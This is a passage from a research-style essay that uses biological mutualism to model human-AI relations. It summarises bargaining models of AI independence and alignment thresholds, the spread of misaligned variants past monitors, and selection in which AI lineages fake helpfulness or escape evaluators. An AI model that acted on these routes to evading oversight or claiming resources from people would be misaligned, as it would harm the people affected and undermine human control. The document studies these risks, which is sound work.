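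Capture tends to make dependence one-sided. Sachs and colleagues argue that hosts usually drive capture, because a host benefits from passing an effective partner to its offspring and from keeping rival strains apart. Some female stinkbugs, for example, have organs that coat their eggs with bacteria. The symbiont loses genes and with them the ability to live anywhere else, while the host often remains independent.

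A host may be able to replace a symbiont that has no other options. Drew and colleagues describe cicadas in which a fungus related to insect parasites took over the work of an ancient bacterial symbiont whose genome had decayed. The cicadas still needed that work done, but no longer needed the bacterium to do it. Chomicki and colleagues call for more research on such differences in dependence between partners, so biologists have less evidence on this than on dependence in general.

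Captured symbionts began as independent organisms and lost abilities over time, whereas AI systems began by depending on people for everything, and developers are working to make them need less help. Deeply dependent symbionts seldom leave because they could not regain the abilities they lost, so their example is not good evidence that a dependent AI would stay. People, however, may lose abilities through disuse, which would make the dependence one-sided in the AI's favour.

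### Unequal partnerships that last

Some very unequal partnerships have lasted a long time. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, gives mitochondria and domesticated species as the best-known examples and notes that neither partnership is balanced.

Mitochondria, which release energy from food in the cells of animals, plants and fungi, descend from bacteria that began living inside another cell more than a billion years ago. Most of their genes have since moved to the cell's nucleus or disappeared. Human mitochondria have genes for only 13 proteins and import the rest, so the host cell controls how they are built and when they multiply. They have lasted because they do essential work and cannot live outside the cell.

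In domestication, one species gains a large influence over the care and reproduction of another. Domesticated animals have often done well in terms of fitness, which biologists measure by offspring. There are more than a billion cattle, while the last known aurochs, their wild ancestor, died in Poland in 1627. But fitness doesn't measure how good an animal's life is. A relationship that biologists would call a successful mutualism might therefore still be bad for people hoping to remain partners of a much more capable AI.

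The extinction of the aurochs also makes it harder to say how cattle would do without people. Early herders could have released their animals to live much as their wild relatives did, but cattle released today would enter a landscape that people have fenced and farmed. The longer a partnership lasts, the less useful its original no-interaction baseline may be for predicting what would happen if it ended now.

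Even a partnership as old as the one between cells and their mitochondria can end when the host finds a replacement. In 2016 a team led by Anna Karnkowska reported that *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism from the gut of a chinchilla, has no mitochondrion at all. The gut has little oxygen, so the organism's ancestors had little use for a mitochondrion as a source of energy. Organisms in such places usually keep a reduced one because it makes iron-sulphur clusters, small structures that many proteins need to work. But the ancestors of *Monocercomonoides* had acquired bacterial genes that let them make the clusters elsewhere in the cell. Like the plants that left their fungi, they had another way to get what they needed, so they could lose the mitochondrion and survive.

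The mitochondrion went extinct in the host lineage. It could not live outside the cell or control whether the cell kept it. Its long record of usefulness did not protect it, because the lineage kept it only while it had a function.

Horses in the United States lost their work much faster. Around 1915 the country had about 26 million horses and mules, which pulled ploughs, wagons and carriages. By 1960 tractors, trucks and cars had replaced them, and only about three million were left. The animals could still work as well as before, but owners bred fewer of them and sent many to slaughter.

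Horse numbers later recovered to several million, largely because people who no longer needed horses for labour still enjoyed riding and keeping them. An AI that cared about people might likewise keep supporting them after it no longer needed their work, but that care would have to come from the AI's goals, because the exchange would no longer give it a reason to support them.

The comparison with horses has limits. People decided how many horses to breed, whereas AI systems do not control human reproduction. Unlike horses, people also own property, make laws and can organise when they see a threat coming. These powers would protect people only for as long as they kept them.

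### Leaving while still using the same land

Unlike an exploiter, a partner that leaves takes nothing more from the one it leaves behind, but only if the two do not need the same resources. When a rhizobium returns to living in the soil, the legume loses a supply of nitrogen, but the bacterium does not compete with it for sunlight. Horses and the people who stopped using them, however, both needed land. Around 1915, roughly a quarter of the harvested cropland in the United States grew feed for horses and mules. As the animals disappeared, farmers could use nearly all of that land for other purposes.

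The host in the earlier example has ten offspring alone and fourteen with a symbiont. Suppose the symbiont leaves but keeps using the same food supply, and the host's offspring fall in proportion to the food it loses. If the former partner takes 40% of the food, the host has only six offspring, four fewer than it would have alone. A parasite that reduced its reproduction by 40% would cause the same loss, but here the host can't improve its position by getting rid of its partner, because the partner has already gone.

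In the field experiments, species lost space to competitors after their partnerships became less valuable. When the acacias produced less nectar, *C. mimosae* lost trees as well as food, because a rival that needed less from the trees took them over. According to Lau and colleagues, long-term fertiliser made legumes less common in the Michigan plots. This was probably because clover's bacteria no longer gave it an advantage over neighbours that were better at using soil nitrogen.

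A competitor can be more dangerous than a parasite. A parasite needs a living host, which usually limits how much harm selection favours. A competitor needs nothing from the species it displaces, and it gains the resources that species was using if the species disappears. An AI that exploited people would have some reason to keep them alive and productive, but it would lose that reason if it stopped needing them.

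According to Mohseni, the researcher Matthew Barnett has argued that an AI that no longer needs people has less reason to harm them. This is plausible if the harm is an attack or the extraction of labour. It is less convincing if both sides want the same electricity, land or minerals, since the AI could then harm people by using more of these resources. The economics writer Noah Smith thinks most people could still have well-paid jobs even if AI were better at every task, but he makes an exception for a similar case. If energy can be turned directly into computing power, he notes, it might be profitable to starve people to make more AI.

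How much people would lose depends on what they could keep after the partnership ended. If AI systems ran on resources that people could not use, or would use only a limited amount of resources, people who had kept their old skills might lose little more than the AI's help. If the systems could use ever more of the land and energy that people use, people would need a way to keep their share. Mohseni includes such losses in the disagreement point, so it can be lower than the no-interaction baseline even if no one fights.

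## A bargaining model of humans and AI

When a partnership with AI weakens, it matters how much the AI still gains from people and how much people would keep if they refused its terms. Mohseni includes both in a bargaining model. Earlier work on such bargaining mostly asked whether humans and AI would fight. In *Will AI and humanity go to war*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argued that two common causes of war, poor information about the other side and promises that neither side can rely on, are especially likely between humans and AI. Mohseni instead asks whether peaceful agreements leave people better off than they were before AI.

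### Resources and payoffs

The model has one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials. People get a share x of it and the AI gets the rest, 1 − x. In the worked examples, the human payoff is

u(x) = 1 − e^(−sx)

where s is the productivity of resources in human hands. The curve rises steeply and then flattens, so the first resources matter most to people. Before AI, people had everything and s was 1, which gave them a payoff of 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. AI raises s, so people can live as well as before on less. Let x_h be the share that leaves them exactly as well off. Setting u(x_h) equal to 1 − 1/e gives x_h = 1/s, so if resources become five times as productive, people need a fifth of them.

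The AI uses its share of resources to pursue its own goal, whatever that is. Its capability, κ, is how much of that goal it achieves per unit of resources when people are helping. People can help only if their share, x, is at least x_p, the amount needed to keep workers, institutions and infrastructure going. If they get less, the AI's output falls to a fraction θ of what it would otherwise be, where θ is the AI's independence. Its output is therefore κ(1 − x) when x is at least x_p, and θκ(1 − x) when x is smaller.

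The last parameter is alignment, α, the weight the AI gives to the human payoff, with the remaining 1 − α going to its own output. When α is zero, the AI gives people resources only in exchange for what they supply. The model assumes only that AI systems act as if they had goals and that these goals can differ from people's, whether or not the systems have an inner life.

### What a bargain guarantees

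Suppose a farmer harvests ten tonnes of grain a year until a company buys the land upstream. The company can divert the river, which would cut the harvest to four tonnes. It offers to leave enough water for six tonnes if the farmer lets its trucks cross the farm. The farmer should accept, since six is better than four, but would have been better off if the company had never come.

The farmer would get four tonnes if bargaining failed, which is the disagreement point, and ten tonnes if the other party did not exist, which is the no-interaction baseline. In bargaining theory, a sensible party never accepts less than its disagreement point, but it may accept less than its baseline. Biologists define mutualism by the baseline, so an agreement can be peaceful and acceptable to both sides without being a mutualism.

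In the model, if bargaining fails, people lose a fraction δ of their pre-AI payoff, so their disagreement point is 1 − δ times that payoff. The loss could come from a conflict or from the AI outbidding them for land and energy. The AI's baseline is what it could now produce with all the resources and no human contribution, although it would never have existed without people.

### When exchange alone can work

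Consider an AI with no alignment. Alone, it produces θκ. If it gives people a share x that keeps them productive, it produces κ(1 − x). It gains from the deal only if

κ(1 − x) > θκ

which simplifies to x < 1 − θ. People gain only if x is greater than x_h, and they contribute only if x is at least x_p. A share that meets all three conditions exists only if

θ < 1 − max(x_h, x_p)

Mohseni's main result on exchange is that greater capability does not by itself change an AI's reason to trade with people, because it raises what the AI can produce alone and what it can produce with people in the same proportion. An AI a thousand times as capable has the same reason to trade, unless it has also become more independent.

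The table shows the case where κ is 10, s is 5 and x_p is 0.05. People then need 20% of the resources to be as well off as before AI, when their payoff was 0.63.

| Independence θ | AI's output alone | AI's output if people get 20% | Most the AI would give | Human payoff at that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 8 | 50% | 0.92 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 8 | 30% | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 8 | 20% | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 8 | 10% | 0.39 |
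| 1.0 | 10 | 8 | 0% | 0 |

Exchange can work only while θ is below 0.8. With κ at 1,000, every output in the table would be a hundred times as large, but the last two columns would not change.

People in this model can withhold at most 1 − θ of the AI's output. Similarly, a plant that can only withdraw support from its bacteria can take away at most what they gain by staying.

The limit rises as resources become more productive. With s at 100, people need only 1% of the resources, and exchange can work up to a θ of 0.99 if people can also stay productive on that share. At full independence, exchange fails however productive resources are, because every unit left to people is a loss to an AI that does not care about them.

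### Bargaining power and threats

Two sides may not choose a deal even if it benefits both. Mohseni predicts their choice with a standard rule from bargaining theory, the asymmetric Nash solution. The rule raises the AI's gain over its disagreement point to the power p and the human gain over the human disagreement point to the power 1 − p, then picks the share that maximizes the product of the two. The exponent p is the AI's bargaining power, which covers advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit to a position.

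In the example with θ at 0.5, any share for people between 20% and 50% would benefit both sides. The following results assume that people would lose half their pre-AI payoff if talks failed. With p at 0.5, people get about 24% and end up 11% better off than before AI. With p at 0.85, they get about 13% and end up nearly a quarter worse off. As p approaches 1, their share falls to about 7.6%, which leaves them with half of what they had before AI. They would have no reason to refuse, because they would get the same payoff if talks failed.

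In general, an uncaring AI with full bargaining power gives people only enough to keep them working or to stop them from walking away, whichever is more. This holds even if the AI depends on people completely. The AI's dependence makes a good deal for people possible, but they need bargaining power to get it.

This gap between possible and actual deals is large in Mohseni's calculations. In one illustrative case, where AI capability rises and people need a third of the resources, a good deal remains possible until θ reaches about 0.67, but people stop getting one at about 0.34. Across 16,384 combinations of the model's parameters, an uncaring AI could have struck a mutually beneficial deal in 62% of combinations and did so in 37%. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not estimates of how likely each outcome is.

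People might also be able to harm the AI if talks failed, for example by cutting off power to data centres. Let γ be the output this would cost the AI, as a fraction of the most it could produce. An uncaring AI will leave people better off than before AI only if

x_h < 1 − θ + γ

The right-hand side adds the two kinds of leverage, dependence and threat. In the example, an AI with θ at 0.9 would need to face a γ above 0.1, and a fully independent one a γ above 0.2. A threat of fixed size matters less to an AI that produces more. If people could destroy three units of output, γ would be 0.3 for an AI with κ at 10, which is enough, but 0.03 for an AI with κ at 100, which is too low.

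The threat of attack can protect people, but it cannot make their relationship with an AI mutualistic, because an AI that gives people resources only to avoid being attacked would be better off if they did not exist.

### How much alignment is enough

Once the AI is fully independent and people have no threat to make, they stay above the baseline only if the AI cares about them. Consider an AI with full bargaining power that has already given people x_h, and suppose it is deciding whether to give slightly more. Each extra unit costs it κ of its own output, which it weights by 1 − α. The unit is worth s/e to people, the slope of their payoff curve at x_h, and the AI weights that by α. It gives more only if αs/e is greater than (1 − α)κ, or

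α > κ / (κ + s/e)

An AI with less bargaining power might give people more than it would choose to. But below some minimum level of alignment, no bargain can leave both sides better off, whatever method they use to reach it.

| Capability κ | Human productivity s | Alignment needed if the AI has full bargaining power | Minimum under any bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
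| 1,000 | 5 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

The required alignment approaches 1 if capability grows while human productivity stays the same, but remains at 0.84 if the two grow together. The individual figures depend on the units used for each side's payoff, so engineers could not use an α of 0.98 as a target to test a system against. The difference between the two trends does not depend on the units.

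An AI trained to care about people may instead care about a measurable stand-in for their welfare, such as their reported satisfaction. This lowers its effective alignment. If the stand-in responds only half as strongly as people's real payoff, an AI with an α of 0.90 bargains like one with an α of 0.82.

### Invasion by less aligned variants

Alignment also has to last as developers copy, modify and retire AI systems. Mohseni considers a population in which aligned variants leave people a share x_a of the resources, misaligned variants leave them nothing, and each variant grows in proportion to what it keeps. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources. An aligned variant then keeps 1 − x_a, while a misaligned one keeps 1 − σq on average. Misaligned variants spread when

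σq < x_a

This condition is the same as the one for cheating rhizobia, with resources in place of offspring. If aligned variants leave people 20% of resources and a caught variant loses half its resources, monitors have to catch at least 40% of misaligned variants to keep them out. That threshold rises to 80% if aligned variants leave people 40%. An aligned AI that does more for people therefore needs stronger enforcement to protect it from competitors.

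The monitors may themselves be AI systems from the same population. If misaligned monitors catch no misaligned variants, detection gets worse as those variants spread, which creates a tipping point. Suppose monitors would catch 90% of misaligned variants if all the monitors were aligned, and the other figures are the same as in the first example. Misaligned variants then die out if they hold less than 56% of the population's resources and take over if they hold more. If the catch rate with all monitors aligned were only 50%, the tipping point would drop to 20%.

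Mohseni also simulated selection along the illustrative path, starting with a population in which 80% of the AIs had an α of at least 0.99. The average human payoff fell below the pre-AI level when θ reached about 0.78 without selection, about 0.71 with slow selection, and about 0.36 with fast selection. In these simulations, detection worsened as capability rose. When detection did not worsen, the average payoff stayed above the pre-AI level for longer.

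One well-aligned AI would not solve the problem by supporting everyone itself. It would give away resources while less aligned AIs kept theirs and grew faster, so its share of the total would shrink. In the model, the human share eventually falls to x_h or lower if any AI with resources is less aligned than a single AI would need to be to prevent this.

All of this holds only if variants that keep more resources spread faster. A developer that copied only the variants people liked would be sanctioning the rest. The condition shows how strong that sanction has to be, but not how strong developers' sanctions actually are.

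### Who holds the leverage

The basic model treats humanity as a single party, although an AI may depend on only some people. Suppose two identical groups can each supply something the AI needs. If one asks for more than its disagreement point (what it would get without a deal), the other can offer to accept slightly less. They undercut each other until neither gets more than its disagreement point, even if the AI could not function without the supply. To gain from the AI's dependence, suppliers have to control something the AI can't get from anyone else, or act together as a single supplier.

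When several AIs compete for the same human partner, they can bid the human share up to 1 − θ, the most that an AI indifferent to human welfare would ever give. This limit still falls to zero as the AIs become independent of humans, and copies of one model might not bid against each other.

In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls what the AI depends on, such as chips and the factories that make them. Even with no alignment, this elite stays better off than before AI until θ passes 0.92. The other 95% need an α of 0.81 to stay better off when θ is only 0.5. But Mohseni also assumes that most people have less bargaining power than the elite and would lose 80% of their pre-AI payoff if talks failed, compared with 20% for the elite. If most people had the elite's values for both, they would need no alignment at a θ of 0.5. The example therefore illustrates the effects of unequal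 power, which the chokepoint result gives one reason to expect.

The result is relevant to proposals to govern AI by controlling chips and data centres. That control could give some people leverage for a long time, but everyone else would depend on how those people used it.

### What is proved and what is assumed

Within the model, Mohseni proves the condition for exchange, the required levels of alignment and the condition for invasion. Mohseni also proves that the human share in any agreement reached with p below 1 never rises when θ, δ or p increases. Other results concern whether an AI can bind itself to future terms and whether it would hide its capability.

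The prediction that mutualism with AI will fail depends on further assumptions about how the parameters change. Mohseni assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it also becomes more independent, gains bargaining power, can harm people more if talks fail, and is less vulnerable to harm from people. These assumptions are plausible but unproven. If the economy kept creating new work that only people could do, θ might never approach 1, and exchange could last however capable AI became.

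Near-perfect alignment is necessary only if the AI's goals are insatiable, meaning that the value the AI gets from extra resources keeps growing relative to what people get from them. In the test of 16,384 combinations, about 42% required an α of 0.9 or more when the value of the AI's output rose with its capability, and none did when that value did not rise.

The model also simplifies production. People are fully productive if their share of resources reaches x_p and contribute nothing otherwise. The total stock of resources never grows, so AI can make resources more useful but cannot find more of them. An AI that could expand into places people had no use for, such as the asteroid belt, might lose little by leaving the existing resources alone.

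### Comparative advantage

One objection to the argument is that people would remain useful even if AI were better at everything. Noah Smith defends this view in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, on the blog Noahpinion. He imagines that in an hour, a certain amount of computing power could do $1,000 worth of work as a doctor or $2,000 worth as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor could do $200 worth. If computing power is scarce, it is better used for engineering, with medicine left to the human. The human has a comparative advantage in medicine because a human gives up less valuable work than the AI does by spending an hour on it.

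In Mohseni's model, this shows that people add something to what AI can produce, so θ is below 1. But exchange requires θ to be below 1 − x_h, so people have to add more than the value of the resources they need. Barnett (2025) similarly argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that comparative advantage guarantees that people can gain by trading, but not that they can earn enough to eat.

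Barnett argues that AI workers and machines can multiply while land cannot. Suppose 10% more land would raise output by about 1%. In the standard formula Barnett uses, multiplying both labour and machines by a million would then cut wages by about 75%, unless technology improved enough to compensate. Barnett expects technology to compensate for a while but not forever, and puts the chance that human wages will fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. People could still live on income from property or welfare.

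*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) offers a stronger version of the objection. In its model, AI can do every kind of work if it has enough computing power, and wages settle at or below the cost of the computing needed to replace a worker. Labour's share of total income falls towards zero, yet workers as a group still earn at least as much as they did before AI. If a representative group of workers withdrew to a zone without AI and produced things the old way, they would earn their old wages. A competitive economy already puts workers where they produce the most, so the group must be producing at least that much outside the zone, and its wages reflect this.

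The proof assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce inputs. If the zone also needed land and energy, it would have to compete with AI for them, and wages could fall. Restrepo responds that people own the land too, so their combined income from wages and rent would still rise.

The zone without AI would let people choose the no-interaction baseline. If they could always withdraw with everything they had before, δ would be zero and no bargain could leave them worse off than before AI. Restrepo's result is therefore compatible with Mohseni's. The dispute is over whether people would keep their property once their only leverage was legal title to it.

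### Growth that makes people cheap to keep

A second objection is that AI will make the world so rich that supporting people will cost almost nothing. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse but most people to become far better off through investments, property and government transfers. They call a tenfold increase in output a very conservative estimate. They compare this future to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens, the other 6%, receive most of the welfare benefits.

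Growth helps people in Mohseni's model. As resources become more productive, people need a smaller share, so exchange can survive at higher levels of independence. If human productivity also keeps pace with AI capability, the required alignment stops rising. Mohseni doubts that human productivity would keep pace indefinitely, because people need some minimum of land, food and energy, while an AI with an open-ended goal can use any amount.

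An independent AI that doesn't care about people still has no reason to support them, however few resources they need. If they need only 1% of resources, it can produce 1% more by giving them nothing. In Barnett and colleagues' account, the reason has to come from property law and governments. They argue that richer countries have consistently spent a larger share of their income on social programmes, and that in developed countries this share rose from less than 10% of output in the early twentieth century to between 15% and 35% today.

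That trend developed while governments needed their citizens as workers and taxpayers. Mohseni cites research finding that states that depend little on their citizens' taxes tend to be less accountable to them. Qatar, which relies largely on gas exports, is one such state. Its citizens are rich without doing most of the work, but their income depends on decisions by a government that does not need their taxes. The comparison is better evidence that growth makes generosity affordable than that generosity will continue.

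### An AI with no reason to do harm

In the discussion of the 2024 post *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett argued that an independent AI has less reason to harm people. He accepted that people would also become easier to harm, but compared them to hunter-gatherers, who rarely interfere with anyone's plans today. If hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments, people who disagreed with them would have a motive to oppose them.

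Mohseni accepts this for an AI that can get what it wants without taking anything people have, since δ is then zero and people keep their baseline. People end up worse off than before AI only if the AI also wants resources they are using, just as people have wanted the land of many hunter-gatherers for farms and cities.

Barnett anticipated a version of this reply. People destroy wild animals' habitats without wishing to harm the animals, and an AI might treat people the same way. He thinks people would fare better than animals because they can negotiate and form agreements, and might keep up by enhancing their own abilities. AIs might also develop norms against harming the less capable, since a more capable AI could later overtake any of them.

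A commenter objected that bargaining would do little to protect people, because the settlement would turn into extortion as AIs came to have less to lose from a war and people had less to offer. In the extreme case, AIs would offer people a painless death in return for not resisting, and people would be better off accepting than fighting. Barnett replied that AIs would create so much additional value that even extortion would be unlikely to leave people worse off than if AIs had never existed, but he acknowledged that he had not fully defended this view.

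In Mohseni's model, trade creates value compared with what each side would get without a deal, which is its disagreement point. For people to end up above their pre-AI baseline, either their disagreement point has to stay near that baseline or they need enough leverage to claim some of the new value. A defence would have to show that one of these conditions holds, because growth in total wealth does not ensure either.

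People may also want to be able to correct or overrule an AI, and might not consider extra wealth a fair exchange for losing that power. In an extension of the model that includes this preference, an AI with full bargaining power leaves people above their baseline only if it is somewhat aligned with them, even if its goals are easy to satisfy. It must be more aligned when correction is more likely to interfere with its goals, but the required alignment does not keep rising with the AI's capability. Barnett's argument is therefore strongest for people who want only a comfortable life.

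### Institutions

The last objection is that law can protect people whether or not AI cares about them. *Consider granting AIs freedom* proposes letting some AIs own property and make contracts. An AI of roughly human ability that wanted only to make paperclips would risk being shut down if it stole. If it could legally buy and sell, it could make more paperclips by trading openly and would have less reason to deceive anyone.

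This is a good argument for the period it describes, but an uncaring AI's gains from trading with people shrink to nothing as it becomes fully independent. The threat of punishment can replace those gains, but only while people can impose a loss that is large relative to what the AI produces. The commenter on the post also doubted that legal systems would work as well among AIs. Courts and police stay mostly honest because nearly everyone in them cares about following the rules, and a population of purely self-interested AIs would need rules that held even when the enforcers wanted to break them.

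Another version of the objection is that AI will remain a tool with no goals of its own. In that case, the second party to the bargain is whoever controls the AI, and α is how much they care about everyone else. Mohseni argues that if laws still bind an AI after people have lost their leverage, either another AI or a constraint built into the AI itself must be enforcing them. If it is another AI, people depend on that AI's goals. Mohseni counts a built-in constraint as a form of alignment.

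Counting such a constraint as alignment makes the conclusion easier to defend, but "alignment" then covers more than α measures. An AI could respect people's property as a fixed rule while giving their payoff no weight. Figures such as 0.84 and 0.98 don't apply to that AI, and training it might be easier or harder than training one that cares about almost nothing except people. The rule would still have to survive copying and retraining. If following it left an AI with fewer resources, variants without the rule would spread whenever the expected sanction was smaller than that loss.

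## A model of selection among AI systems that depend on human help

In Mohseni's invasion condition, misaligned AI spreads unless monitors take away enough of its resources. Lo and Zhao study another pressure on AI systems, their need for human help when something breaks. They find that competition for this help could make AI systems useful to people even if no system plans ahead or cares about anyone. This requires that people be good at telling which systems have helped them and that the systems recover poorly on their own.

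### Instances, lineages and shared failures

The individuals in the model are instances, each a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a standard AI model. Instances that inherit the same policy, such as those of one AI model family, form a lineage. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year. An instance's offspring are the instances that its earnings pay for in the next cycle.

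In each generation, an instance either provides a service to people, such as maintaining infrastructure, or is "self-directed", meaning it puts everything it earns into replication. Providing the service costs a fraction c of the instance's earnings. Lo and Zhao call instances that provide it "aligned", describing only what they do, whereas Mohseni's α describes what an AI wants. The inherited trait is f, the share of a lineage's instances that provide the service in any one generation.

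In each generation, a failure hits all the instances at once with probability p, for example because they share weights, hardware or a power supply. People then restore each helpful instance with probability t, the targeting accuracy, and each self-directed instance with probability 1 − t. At t = 1 people restore only helpful instances, and at t = 0.5 they restore both kinds at the same rate. Instances may also recover without human help. Let h be the number of offspring an instance leaves after a failure without human help, divided by the number that human help adds.

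### Why benefits to everyone favour no lineage

If people restore AI of every kind equally, helpful lineages bear the burden of helping but gain no advantage over their rivals, however generous people become. When t is 0.5, selection therefore favours AI that gives no help, even if AI could not survive a single failure without people.

When people target accurately, helping works like insurance. Take p = 0.02 and c = 0.10, and suppose that people restore every instance that helped and no others, and that instances cannot recover alone. Fifty generations then contain one failure on average. A lineage that never helps grows fastest until the failure and then dies out, because nobody restores it. A lineage that always helps gets all its instances back, but leaves 10% fewer offspring in each of the other 49 generations. If a fifth of a lineage's instances help, it loses only 2% of its offspring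 in a normal generation and four-fifths of its instances in the failure. After 50 generations with one failure, it is about 13 times as large as the lineage that always helps.

The mixed lineage wins because growth compounds over generations. In the long run, selection favours the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth. A lineage that leaves more offspring per generation on average can still lose if a rare failure nearly wipes it out.

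### The favoured share of helpful behaviour

When people provide only restoration and t is above 0.5, the share of helpful behaviour with the highest long-run growth is

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − t)/(2t − 1) − (1 − p)h/(2t − 1)

or zero if this is negative, and one if it is greater than one.

p/c is the value of helping as insurance. It rises with the frequency of failures and falls with the cost of the service. The term containing 1 − t, which Lo and Zhao call leakage, is subtracted to account for help that reaches self-directed instances by mistake. The term containing h, which they call substitution, is subtracted to account for recovery that instances can manage alone. Both subtracted terms are divided by 2t − 1, the difference between a helpful instance's chance of restoration and a self-directed one's, so poor targeting also makes self-restoration more damaging.

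The table gives the favoured share when p is 0.02 and c is 0.10.

| Targeting accuracy t | h = 0 | h = 0.05 | h = 0.10 | h = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 20% | 15% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 0.95 | 15% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 8% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With no self-restoration, selection favours any help only if t exceeds about 0.86. Even with perfect targeting, the share reaches zero when h is about 0.20, so selection stops favouring help while people still supply about five-sixths of a helpful instance's recovery. In Mohseni's worked example, by contrast, exchange could last until an AI produced 80% of its output alone.

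These figures depend heavily on p, and Lo and Zhao know of no record of failures that could be used to estimate it. If such failures occurred in one generation in ten, p/c would be 1, and perfect targeting of AI that could not recover alone would favour constant help.

People can also reward helpful instances in normal times, with data, hardware or money. Let B be the reward as a fraction of an instance's normal earnings, and suppose people hand it out with the same accuracy t. Selection then favours constant help whenever

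(2t − 1)B ≥ c

With perfect targeting and c at 0.10, a 10% reward is enough, no matter how rare failures are or how well AI recovers on its own. Regular payment is therefore much more effective than rescue after rare disasters. But because B is a fraction of what an instance earns, people would have to pay more as AI became more productive.

The insurance also requires a lineage to divide its behaviour, with some instances helping while others replicate. Lo and Zhao consider the opposite extreme, in which all instances of a lineage do the same thing in each generation. Selection then favours either constant help or none. By their formula, with p = 0.02 and c = 0.10, selection favours constant help only if h is below about 0.006 under perfect targeting, or if t is above about 0.994 with no self-restoration. Copies of a model do different jobs for different users, so their behaviour may vary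 enough to provide some insurance, but the shares in the table are too optimistic for closely coordinated systems.

### Investment in self-restoration

A lineage could spend part of its earnings on its own means of recovery, such as spare data centres. Selection then depends on which use of earnings yields more recovery. One unit of recovery is the amount that people provide to an instance they restore. Helping costs c and raises the expected amount of human restoration by 2t − 1, so each unit of earnings spent on helping yields (2t − 1)/c units of recovery. With perfect targeting (t = 1) and c = 0.10, it yields ten units.

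If investment yields fewer than ten, selection favours helping 20% of the time and investing nothing. If it yields more than ten, selection favours giving no help and spending the same 2% of earnings on the lineage's own recovery. The best lineage can do some of both only if investment yields exactly ten.

The switch is abrupt, unlike the gradual decline in the table, where self-restoration requires no investment. The favoured share stays at 20% as the technology improves and then drops to zero, so a record of steady helpfulness would give no warning. The population might still change slowly, because lineages that invest have only a tiny advantage just past the switch and would need many generations to replace the others unless the technology kept improving.

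### Too little help to go round

AI can also become less dependent without gaining any new ability. If people can provide only a fixed amount of restoration, each instance gets less of it as instances multiply, and h rises. If h started at 0.02 in the worked example, a roughly tenfold increase in the number of instances would end selection for helping.

Whether selection for helping returns depends on how well AI can grow without people. Lo and Zhao show that if a fully self-directed lineage can keep growing without human restoration, the favoured share eventually falls to zero and stays there. If it can't, failures keep reducing the number of instances. In one of their simulations, these losses repeatedly brought back selection for helping.

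Dilution affects help that people have to ration, such as replacement hardware or engineers' time. Lo and Zhao drop the assumption of a fixed supply when they model help such as a software patch, which can repair any number of copies.

### Why people might stop targeting

Finding out which AI systems have helped takes effort, and if everyone benefits from helpful AI, people who don't check get the same benefit without that effort. Lo and Zhao model this as natural selection among people, some of whom inherit a tendency to restore the systems that have helped, while others restore AI indiscriminately. If both groups benefit equally from helpful AI, the share of people who check falls towards zero, and helpful AI then disappears too.

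Targeting can survive if the people who do it keep enough of the benefit for themselves, but only if enough people do it. In the worked example with no self-restoration, more than 71% of people would have to target perfectly before selection favoured any help from AI. Targeting brings no return below that level, so it tends to decline further, while above it more targeting makes AI more helpful, which increases the return. As AI influences people's lives more, fewer people need to target for it to be worthwhile, so targeting might survive if AI spread quickly and die out if it spread slowly.

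Inherited tendencies do not convincingly explain how people would treat AI, because people can change their practices within a few years and governments can pay inspectors out of taxes. But the free-rider problem does not depend on inheritance. A company that tests AI systems carefully pays for all the testing, while its competitors may benefit from the better systems that result.

### Whether people survive

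Selection can favour some help but not enough. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful instances raise the growth rate of the human population, that self-directed ones lower it, and that both effects become stronger as AI becomes more numerous relative to people. Suppose AI can outgrow people without human restoration and there is no limit to how strong its effects can become. People then survive in the long run if f is greater than

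harm / (benefit + harm)

and die out if it is smaller. Harm here is the effect of a unit of self-directed activity, and benefit is the effect of a unit of helpful activity. If the two are equal, instances have to help more than half the time. With perfect targeting and h at 0.10, the favoured share in the worked example is only 10%, so helpful activity would have to do more than nine times as much good as self-directed activity did harm.

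In the model, AI that cannot recover from failures without human help does not drive people to extinction. As the human population shrinks, it can restore less of the AI population, so later failures leave fewer AI systems to do harm. In one simulation, the AI population collapsed, people recovered, and AI then began to grow again. A parasite that needs living hosts faces a similar limit. The human population could still decline severely.

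Where AI can recover alone, the outcome may depend on luck. A larger human population can provide more restoration, which favours more helpful AI, and this helps the population grow. The same feedback can run in reverse. Lo and Zhao simulated 1,000 futures that differed only in when failures occurred, and in 52% of them AI became helpful enough within ten human generations for people to survive. In one of these, five failures in the first human generation held AI back while the human population grew. In another simulation, with only one early failure, AI multiplied before it had become helpful enough, so the human population declined.

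Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of parameters to see how demanding the survival condition is, all with no self-restoration and no rewards in normal times. Selection favoured enough help in 2.4% of them. A reward worth 20% of normal earnings raised this to 36.4%. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges chosen and are not estimates of the chance that people will survive. Lo and Zhao also assume that self-directed AI is harmful. If it used only resources that people did not need, people could survive without its help.

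### Penalties that favour evasion

People currently have a more direct influence on which AI systems spread, because they can refuse to deploy or fund those that seem self-directed. Suppose evaluators misjudge an instance 10% of the time, and any instance they judge to be self-directed loses a fraction of its offspring as a penalty. In the model, a lineage can avoid penalties by faking helpfulness or by replicating beyond the evaluators' reach. In Lo and Zhao's example, real help reduces an instance's offspring by 10%, faking it by 15% and escape by 20%. The table shows how many offspring each type leaves, compared with a self-directed instance that faces no penalty.

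| Penalty | Self-directed | Helpful | Faking | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
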